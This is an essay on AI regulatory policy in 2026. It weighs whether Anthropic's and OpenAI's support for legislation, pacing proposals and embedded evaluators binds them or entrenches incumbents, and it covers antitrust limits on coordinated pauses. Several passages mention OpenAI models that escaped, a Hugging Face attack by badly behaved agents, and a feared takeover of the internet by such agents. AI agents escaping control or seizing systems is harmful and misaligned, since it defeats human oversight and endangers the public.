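Self-protection is the better explanation, though Hashim's account of why Anthropic wanted to protect itself is incomplete. He attributes the draft to the company's having been targeted by a capricious government. But Anthropic objected to early enforcement in its 2024 letters on SB 1047, long before that dispute, so it has distrusted this kind of power under two administrations.

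A sincere lab could share that distrust. If it believes the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier, it will want to stop a hostile government from shutting that company down. A profit-seeking lab would want the same protection, so the court clause is poor evidence of which kind of lab Anthropic is. The missing standards for evaluators are more troubling. Standards would have given officials no power to punish Anthropic, and leaving them out helps any lab that doesn't want a demanding auditor. Haste could also explain the omission, since the draft was unfinished and the chief executive hadn't read it.

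The episode damages Amodei's claim that Anthropic has always asked for the same things in every setting. He admits that the private text went further on preemption than it should have. Nobody can know whether the company would have corrected it without the leak.

### After the leak

Anthropic's position on state law has changed considerably since September. The draft would have replaced state rules on several subjects. In an October reply, Cimino conceded some of that authority to the states. By December, Amodei was saying that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed.

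The politics had also changed. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 30 November that Democrats would take control of both chambers of Congress in January and that their leaders wanted an AI bill. A lab sacrifices less by giving up preemption when fewer legislators insist on it. Nevertheless, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

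In the December post, Amodei promised to support bills or seek amendments to them depending on how well they matched five elements. These are internal risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs with employee-level access, waiting periods to limit how fast AI systems improve their successors, and the power to hold back models on safety grounds. Evaluators with that access would clearly improve on the draft, which lets the lab choose an auditor who has not met any standard. But the list does not specify who could hold back a model or what they would have to prove, and the draft was weakest on this question.

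Amodei hadn't decided whether Anthropic would write another bill. He thought it might work better to give legislators an informal framework and let them use parts of it in their own bills. That could well produce better laws, since members of Congress would do the drafting. It would also leave outsiders with no text to compare with the company's promises.

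## Is a jointly agreed slowdown a safety measure or a cartel?

The waiting periods that Amodei wants written into law are part of a larger plan to slow AI development across the industry. Critics of that plan accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture and also of wanting to form a *cartel*, a group of competitors that agree to produce less or charge more.

Amodei (2026) published his plan for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which he thought could outpace anyone's ability to control them. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which he took as a warning. He feared that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He believed an extra year or two of safety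 research could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Amodei's example was METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic committed to this step whatever the other labs did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination among the labs were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

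Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November and was mostly about legislation. Lifland (2026) quotes its main terms in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Government agencies or testers they license would have to test frontier models, and the government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. A lab that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The wait is meant to prevent a chain of models that each build the next without human involvement.

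### What Anthropic does alone

Anthropic has started doing some of this without a law.

| Measure | What Amodei asks of the law | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps to build its successor | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Evaluators inside the lab | Compulsory for every frontier lab | Evaluators have started work |
| Holding back models | Government power to block training, internal use or release | Next pretraining run delayed from November to January; general release of new frontier models paused until its misuse filters improve |

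The details in the last column come mainly from Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. She also reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several of its most senior people working on capabilities.

The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait for every model improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait kept up throughout would postpone it by about two weeks. The six-week delay to pretraining, which got the headlines, would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the lab's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland says all these figures are very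 uncertain and thinks the last figure is slightly too low.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of the commercial cost, though investors didn't seem alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Anthropic also says it will use the delay to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, which Lifland's figure doesn't measure. Anthropic's competitors don't share these burdens, so its acceptance of them is fairly good evidence of its motives, but it can drop all of them whenever it likes.

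Other labs have agreed to the inspections more readily than to the slowdown. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators within a day of the September essay, and Elon Musk responded favourably. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and says the administration was considering giving the accord legal force. Amodei welcomed the accord, saying it advocated steps similar to his own. But its terms do not amount to a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed them up as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The day before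 Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind attributed the recent gains in its Gemini models to AI's help in building its own successors.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause takes the same form, because rival labs would be promising one another to hold back their products.

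He considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the labs sign a contract with each other, the risk is high. If each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, the risk falls in between, because one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

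Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards an agreement meant to reduce catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But a lab's lawyers would have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages, and that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves.

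Felstead wrote this in June about Anthropic's earlier suggestion that it would probably pause if its competitors verifiably did too. In September, Amodei wrote that it would help, for antitrust reasons, if the government would "mediate or at least enable" discussions among the labs. Government involvement might not protect the labs. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that officials had known about it and gone along with it. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had reached an understanding with California on tighter emissions limits, though it closed the case a few months later without taking action.

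Formal protection works better. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also help by issuing guidance on when they would weigh a safety pause's benefits instead of treating the pause as illegal per se, but the guidance wouldn't bind the states or private plaintiffs. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because labs that obey a law aren't conspiring with one another.

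The November proposals are therefore less open to the cartel charge than the September ones, because a waiting period set by Congress needs no agreement among the labs. The labs can also lobby for such a law together. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act doesn't stop competitors from jointly asking for legislation, even if their aim is to hurt a rival. Antitrust law thus gives labs a good reason to seek a slowdown through Congress, whether they want it for safety or to hold back competitors.

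### Would the labs profit from going slower?

A joint slowdown could be profitable for AI labs even if none of them cared about safety. Suppose each of three labs spends $2 billion on a new flagship model every three months, mainly because customers would leave if it didn't. If all three agree to release one every six months instead, each saves $4 billion a year and none loses customers to the others. Customers wait longer for better models and may pay more for the old ones. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was making the plan sound practical, but critics could quote the phrase to describe a cartel.

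Competitors have agreed to hold back technology before. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. That agreement held back safety for the public, while Amodei's would slow capabilities so that safety could catch up. The public might therefore gain from his agreement, but it could still be challenged in court.

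The waiting period is the part of the plan that looks least like a cartel. It limits how a lab may use a new model in its own research, but as Amodei describes it, the lab could still sell the model to customers from the first day. A power to block releases, by contrast, directly keeps products off the market. Customers would eventually notice a waiting period too, because later generations would arrive more slowly. But companies that wanted only to raise prices would probably not choose a rule that left them free to sell everything they had.

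### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied to the September essay within a day or so. He wrote that Amodei and Altman *are* the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that supersedes product liability. He added that if they insisted on their own regulatory framework, everyone would know that this was another bid for regulatory capture.

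Sacks is right that nothing stops a lab from slowing down by itself. Felstead agrees that a decision a lab makes alone raises little antitrust concern, and two months later Anthropic made several such decisions. But Sacks told two competitors to "agree", and the Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors. He also can't promise them immunity, because an adviser to the president can't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.

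A lab that slows down alone can reduce some dangers, although the usual objection is that it loses ground without making the world safer. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would only change who the front-runner is, and that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. But suppose three equally advanced labs each have a 2% chance a year of letting a dangerous model escape, so that the chance of at least one escape is about 5.9%. If one lab halves its own risk by slowing down, the total falls to 4.9%. If all three do so, it falls to 3.0%. The lab that acts alone achieves about a third of the possible benefit and bears the whole commercial cost, and it achieves less if its customers move to labs that take more risks.

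Amodei's own theory also counts against the usual answer. He believes that when Anthropic adopts a good practice, competition for staff and customers pushes other labs to copy it, an effect he calls "very strong". If he is right, a lab that slows down alone should achieve more than Anthropic's argument about front-runners implies. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits the theory, but embedded evaluators burden a lab less than delay would, and nobody has yet shown that the same pressure can make competitors slow down.

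A lab's insistence on a law can't serve as Sacks's test for capture, because a lab that truly feared the race would insist on one too, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. The terms of the law it wants are better evidence. Anthropic's position on liability now counts against the charge of capture. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that regulation should not replace or weaken existing liability, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Sacks's complaint fits OpenAI better, since OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for disasters. Erickson's objection in The Alpena News that the September essay said nothing about product liability was fair at the time, but Amodei has since answered it. Amodei still rejects Sacks's view that liability is enough, and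 Shavell's point about companies that can't pay for the harm they cause supports him.

Sacks's challenge still has some use, because a lab that called a slowdown urgent but did nothing until Congress acted would deserve suspicion. Anthropic has done something, though its 14 days suggest that it won't accept most of the delay it wants for everyone unless others do too.

### Critics who want more regulation

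Like Sacks, Hanley and Rao (2026) object to an exemption. Their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calls the industry's request for one "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. They come from the movement for stronger antitrust enforcement, so they share Sacks's suspicion of a cartel but not his preference for leaving AI companies largely to the market.

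They are probably right that labs don't need a broad exemption from antitrust law. Labs can already publish safety research, report attacks to one another and adopt the same tests without promising to hold back a product. But "a ruse" goes further than the evidence, because Felstead, who has no stake in the labs, concludes that their lawyers would have good reason to advise against a binding pause. He too opposes a broad exemption and wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions to prevent it from being used to hide ordinary collusion.

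Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic. Karpf points to a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could enforce existing law against AI companies much more aggressively. That wouldn't require a new framework from the labs, but suing over past harms would do little about a danger that nobody has seen yet.

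Lifland objects that the plan is too weak. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, while Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. If Lifland is right about how long safety research will take, a 60-day wait is far too short, regardless of who profits from it.

### Is METR independent?

An agreed slowdown depends on outsiders who can tell whether a lab is keeping its word. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, can't provide that check. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Sacks replied that METR is not an outsider, because it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

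Erickson tries to document the ties. He notes that the Survival and Flourishing Fund directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, and that Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. He says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Tallinn led it and Moskovitz was one of several participants. More importantly, the grants Erickson describes went to advocacy groups and to a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. He expects METR to become the official evaluator, but he identifies no payment to it from either man.

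METR has said that it runs on donations and took no payment from AI companies for its earlier evaluations, though the companies gave it free access to models and computing credits. About $17 million came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by TED. Its reliance on donations answers the suspicion that labs buy its conclusions, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a donor who owns shares in a lab could share the lab's interest. METR could settle much of this by publishing every large donor's holdings in AI companies.

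METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research is weak evidence either way about METR's independence. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff, and the findings came out a few weeks before the November essay. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. That supports Amodei's warning about speed, but investors might welcome it too.

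Karpf worries about what happens to evaluators who stay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, he writes, so people who sit beside its staff and do similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR studied Anthropic's speed at the company's invitation, which fits Gyges's point about authority. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks by law, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

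A statute could give evaluators that authority, and rules on pay and later employment could reduce the temptation Karpf describes. But the statute would also make METR's donors matter more. An evaluator with ties to Anthropic's investors might be too lenient with Anthropic. If Congress sent the same evaluator into Google, Meta or a new challenger, the evaluator would see the secrets of Anthropic's competitors and could help decide whether they had to stop. Those companies would struggle to trust even an honest evaluator in that position, so a law would need several evaluators, and each lab should be able to reject one whose main donors own shares in a competitor.

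## Which tests can tell self-binding support from entrenching support?

Outsiders can read the law a lab backs and watch how the lab behaves while legislators work on it. The text is the better guide to how the law would affect competition. Outsiders can't observe the lab's motives, but they can infer them better from its behaviour than from the text. Each of the ten tests below has a weakness that may let a cynical lab pass or make a sincere one fail.

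### Tests of the law

A legislator can begin by checking whether the law would require more than its backer already does. If a lab already runs every test and publishes every report in the bill, compliance costs it almost nothing, while a rival may have to start from scratch. But this check is unfair to a lab that adopted good practices early, because a bill it supports will seem to add nothing to what it already does. The check also doesn't account for the value of stopping a lab from abandoning those practices later. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over a two-year period.

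A more demanding test is whether the law could block the release of the backer's own next model. Blocking a release hurts a lab far more than requiring a report does, so few labs would ask for such a power just to look good. But officials may find the power impossible to use. Applying the law's wording to a past incident, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July, can show whether officials could have acted in time. The power may also restrict developers of open-weight models the most, so a law can pass this test and still entrench closed labs.

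Exemptions for small and new developers are easier to check. If a law exempts these developers, only established companies pay to comply, and newcomers gain ground. But looking only at the revenue threshold would be a mistake. SB 53's compute threshold also exempted most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, and an exemption that ends at $500 million in revenue does little for the few challengers big enough to threaten a leading lab.

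It also matters who writes the standards and who can tighten them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines an OpenAI proposal and argues that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI also defines what counts as dangerous. If the labs supply the benchmarks, even a neutral statute will in practice enforce the industry's own rules. But most of the expertise is inside the labs, so a regulator that refused their help might write useless standards. An agency that can tighten its standards can usually loosen them too, or aim them at one company.

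Legislators should also check whether the law leaves liability and stronger state laws intact, because it may remove more constraints on labs than it adds. A federal law that displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws would relieve the largest labs but wouldn't help startups, which are already exempt from the main duties. However, keeping every state law also favors large companies, because they have more lawyers to handle many different sets of rules. A strong federal law might therefore be better for safety and competition even if it displaced some state rules.

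### Tests of the backer

If a lab's private drafts of a bill match its public statements, it probably wants the rules it publicly supports. Outsiders usually see these drafts only after a leak, though, so a lab whose drafts leak may look worse than labs whose drafts stay secret. A weaker private draft can also be an honest compromise with legislators who would reject the public version. Congress could make the comparison fairer by publishing any bill text that a company gives to a member's office.

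A lab can also adopt a rule before the law requires it. This costs money immediately and shows that the rule is workable, but it makes a later law look less demanding because the lab already complies. Legislators should therefore compare the law with what the lab did before adopting the rule, as well as with what it does now. Waiting for a law doesn't prove that a lab is insincere. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a LessWrong post, points out that labs can't act alone on the risks they find without losing ground to competitors.

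A lab could reveal the most about its motives by backing a rule that hurts it more than its rivals, because in the signalling model a lab that cared only about profit would lose by doing so. Such rules are rare, since legislators usually write laws for a whole industry. Outsiders also can't see the labs' costs, and a lab may misjudge those costs, as R.J. Reynolds did with tobacco.

Legislators can test a lab's support for a bill by proposing an amendment that removes the advantage the lab would gain from it. Suppose a lab backs compulsory testing for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A legislator could propose that companies below $5 billion get the tests free and that larger ones pay for them. The same models would go through the same tests, so a lab that wanted only safety should have little objection. The amendment must preserve the safety benefit, or a sincere lab will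 have a good reason to refuse. It also needs a realistic chance of passing, or the lab could accept it without risking its advantage.

Another test is whether a lab supports measures that make it easier for competitors to enter, such as public computing centres or subsidised testing. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs the industry to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. If that is right, helping to fund a serious new competitor would be a real sacrifice for Anthropic. Supporting a university cluster wouldn't be, because a few hundred chips can't produce a frontier model in any useful time. OpenAI cited its support for wider access to research computing in its letter opposing SB 1047. A sincere lab may well fail this test, since it may think that more frontier companies would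 make the race more dangerous.

### Four cases

The table applies the tests to Anthropic's support for SB 53, its June 2026 framework, its draft bill that leaked in October, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on 2 June 2026. The OpenAI blueprint would base a federal law on the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt state rules on the same risks. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it couldn't block them.

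"Self-binding" means the evidence shows the backer accepting a real burden or limit. "Entrenching" means the evidence shows an advantage for established labs. "Neither" means the evidence is missing, slight or evenly split.

| Test | SB 53, backed by Anthropic | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's leaked draft | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires more than the backer already does | Neither: close to existing practice | Self-binding: compulsory outside reviews, with penalties | Neither: the lab may choose an undemanding evaluator | Neither: OpenAI already works with CAISI |
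| Could stop the backer's next model | Neither: no such power | Self-binding: an agency could block releases | Neither: a court must first find mass harm imminent | Neither: CAISI can't block |
| Exempts small and new developers | Self-binding: main duties start at $500 million in revenue | Neither: spares startups, but not newcomers that spend heavily | Self-binding: has a $500 million revenue test | Neither: gives no threshold |
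| Who writes and can tighten the standards | Neither: each large lab writes its own framework | Self-binding: an agency reviews coverage yearly, and government sets evaluator standards | Neither: only Congress can tighten them | Entrenching: CAISI develops its methods with the labs |
| Leaves liability and stronger state law intact | Self-binding: other states remain free to go further | Self-binding: no immunity, and preemption only by an equally strong law | Entrenching: keeps liability but displaces state frontier laws | Entrenching: rejects blanket immunity but displaces state frontier laws |
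| Private drafts match public statements | Neither: Anthropic's earlier draft is unpublished | Neither: the mismatch counts under the leaked draft | Entrenching: preempts state law on weaker terms than promised | Neither: no private text is known |
| Backer adopts the rule before it must | Self-binding: published a safety policy in 2023 | Self-binding: evaluators now work inside the company | Self-binding: already publishes safety plans and uses evaluators | Self-binding: tests models with CAISI voluntarily |
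| Hurts the backer more than rivals | Neither: similar duties for all large labs | Neither: effects point both ways | Neither: weak rules help rivals too | Neither: similar duties for all large labs |
| Backer accepts amendments that remove its advantage | Neither: no clear test | Neither: no clear test | Self-binding: promised to narrow preemption | Neither: no clear test |
| Backer supports measures that ease entry | Neither: the law plans a public computing cluster but doesn't fund it | Neither: would help new evaluators, not new developers | Neither: no such measure reported | Neither: would help new evaluators, not new developers |

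All four cases pass the early-adoption test, so it doesn't separate them. Adding up the marks would also be misleading, because a lab could earn several self-binding marks for gestures that cost it little and a single entrenching mark for a clause worth billions.

ARI's point about broken commitments only partly supports a self-binding mark for making Anthropic's safety policy a legal duty under SB 53, because the law lets a developer rewrite its own framework as long as it publishes its reasons. Anthropic can no longer go without a policy, but it keeps most of its freedom to weaken the one it has.

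The framework's blocking power is less firm than it appears in the table. Anthropic (2026) presents it as one of several possible approaches, alongside fines, and says that policymakers could begin with something lighter. In the strictest version, an agency could forbid a developer to release further models until it corrected a violation. Violations would include a missing risk report and an evaluator's finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. This power could stop Anthropic's next release, so it is marked as self-binding in the table. But a legislature that chose only fines could still claim to be following the framework.

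The preemption clause in the leaked draft contradicted Anthropic's public position because it didn't meet the company's condition of an equally strong federal law. The court clause didn't by itself contradict that position, since the framework also lists going to court as an option.

The draft would have kept some protection for the public because it preserved state common law on liability, according to a reply from Cimino that Mowshowitz quotes. It still gets an entrenching mark because it would have freed the largest labs from state duties that most smaller developers don't have. The advantage would have been modest, since the draft replaced those duties with federal ones. Anthropic later promised to narrow the preemption clause, which is a real concession, but it came after a leak and a public backlash, so it is weaker evidence of self-binding support than a private concession would have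 been.

The framework could burden Anthropic most through its low compute threshold, or open-weight developers most through its blocking power. It would also set up channels for labs to report distillation to the government and to one another, which would mainly protect closed models. Nobody has published figures showing which effect is larger.

OpenAI gets an entrenching mark for standards because CAISI would work with frontier developers on its methods for measuring self-improvement, using measurements the developers supply. OpenAI could fairly answer that nobody else has the data and that CAISI would have the final say. Khan suggests publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving final authorship with the public body. If OpenAI accepted those conditions, the mark should change to neither self-binding nor entrenching.

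The preemption test is harder to apply. Khan warns that Congress could preempt state laws years before CAISI had working methods to replace them. OpenAI says the state laws should be a foundation for federal law, not its endpoint. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, says the three states had helped the country move towards a common baseline. Yet OpenAI had lobbied against the California law a year earlier. The blueprint also rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, although OpenAI had supported the Illinois liability shield that spring, and these two positions are compatible only because the shield came with conditions.

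Khan also calls the blueprint's audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for startups that are about to reach the frontier. That criticism could have justified rating the blueprint as entrenching on exemptions, but the blueprint says it doesn't want to lock today's industry structure into law. Nobody can judge whether it would do so until OpenAI names a threshold and says who pays.

### Evidence worth gathering

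Several of the cells marked "neither" would change if outsiders had better records. American companies report each quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but they don't have to say which side they took or what wording they requested. State committee reports often list a bill's supporters and opponents. A researcher could collect those positions for every frontier AI bill, estimate what each clause would cost each lab, and check whether labs mostly support the clauses that cost them least. The study would also have to include the labs' trade groups.

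Legislators could get useful evidence sooner by asking every lab for a written position on the same bill, preferably one that no lab wrote. A suitable candidate is the Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws. Legislators could ask each lab whether it would support the bill without the override. A lab that said no would have to explain why it would accept a federal duty only if state laws were overridden.

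Tran and colleagues compared the evidence that different kinds of commenters supplied in public comments on AI, but they didn't test whether agencies changed their rules in response. They cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

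A next step would be to compare what a lab asked for with what an agency changed. Even a close match wouldn't prove capture, as Tran and colleagues note, citing Carpenter, because the agency might have agreed with the lab for good reasons. The best evidence of capture would be changes that helped the lab, had no support from independent experts and made the rule less safe.

Share prices could show what investors expect a rule to do. An *event study* estimates how much of a share's price movement is not due to movement in the wider market. Suppose a lab's shares normally move 1.5% when the market moves 1%. If the market rises 2% on the day a bill clears a committee and the lab's shares rise 5%, the unexplained gain is 2 percentage points. Comparing such gains at the leading labs and at smaller AI companies would show which companies investors expected the rule to help.

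The jump in Anthropic's shares that Nitzberg reported can't serve as this kind of test, because the company also announced its training delay that day. A proper study would use many votes and court rulings, but it would still be difficult because many challengers have no public shares. Investors also often see a law coming, which is why John Binder's *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (1985), a study of 20 major American regulatory changes, found share prices to be of limited use.

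Counting new companies before and after a law would be a more direct test, but there are too few frontier labs for it to give a quick answer. Suppose two new developers reach the frontier in an average year and a law cuts that to one. If arrivals are random, a year with one newcomer or none would happen about 41% of the time even if the law had no effect, so one such year would be weak evidence. Over five years, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing five or fewer newcomers instead of the expected ten if the law had no effect. Frontier labs also sell everywhere, so there is no unaffected state to compare with California.

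Researchers could get results sooner by checking whether companies stay just below a threshold. If many developers had revenue slightly below $500 million and almost none had revenue slightly above it, the law would probably be holding some of them back. Private companies would have to give regulators their revenue figures in confidence. No published study appears to have measured entry around a frontier AI law or run an event study of one, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

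### Ways to reduce entrenchment

Legislators don't have to wait for this evidence, because they can make a law less entrenching whatever its backer's motive. Most ways of doing this reduce safety somewhat.

A law could replace a single threshold with duties that grow as a company does, so that they don't all arrive when its revenue crosses $500 million. But a small company might build a dangerous model while its duties are still light. Ball estimated in 2025 that the cost of an expensive AI capability falls by about 90% within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in two years, which many exempt companies could afford. A law could limit this risk by exempting small developers from reports and audits but still requiring a basic test of any model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

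Someone has to pay for that test. Khan points out that private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to examine, but only about five companies now build frontier models. A government team could test all their models without charging fees or depending on the labs for income. Anthropic's framework also says that government evaluators could eventually supplement or replace private ones. But a single team may miss safety problems that a second would have caught, and it may have to recruit from the labs it tests. Limiting staff moves between the team and the labs would reduce this conflict of interest but make experts harder to hire.

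If legislators prefer private evaluators, they could stop labs from choosing lenient ones. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund pay for the evaluations. If labs contributed in proportion to revenue, one with $50 billion in revenue would pay a hundred times as much as one with $500 million. But a randomly assigned evaluator may know less about a particular model than one who has studied it for years. Rotating evaluators would also give more people access to unreleased models, so evaluators would need security nearly as good as the labs' own.

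Deadlines for officials protect challengers that might run out of cash during a long review. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI could evaluate ten models a year and developers submitted fifteen, five might be released untested. Large labs could make the backlog worse by submitting several models at once. Khan would rather give officials a limited extension than grant permission automatically. A fair compromise might be to allow the extension only when early results gave officials a specific reason for concern, though they would have no such results for models they hadn't started testing.

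Legislators could also require the regulator to publish proposed standards, invite comments and explain its decisions. This makes it harder for a lab to shape a rule in private meetings, but it takes time. Khan cites as a warning a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. AI standards delayed that long could be badly out of date. To allow a faster response, legislators could let the regulator issue emergency rules that take effect at once and expire after six months, but stop it from repeatedly renewing them without the full procedure.

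Expiry dates can limit the advantages that incumbents win. The House discussion draft that Roll Call described would have preempted state laws for only three years, after which Congress would have had to decide again. Expiry dates should apply to preemption and similar privileges but not to safety duties, which might otherwise lapse just as models became more dangerous. Even then, states may be slow to replace the laws they lost, and lobbyists can push to extend the privilege each time it comes up for renewal.

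Public computing would help newcomers more directly than any exemption, because chips cost them far more than compliance does. But it would also increase the number of organisations that could train a dangerous model. Governments could require users to meet the same security and testing standards they expect of large labs, and provide the security and testing for free. Serious newcomers would keep most of the benefit, though some academic researchers would find the security rules hard to reconcile with open publication.
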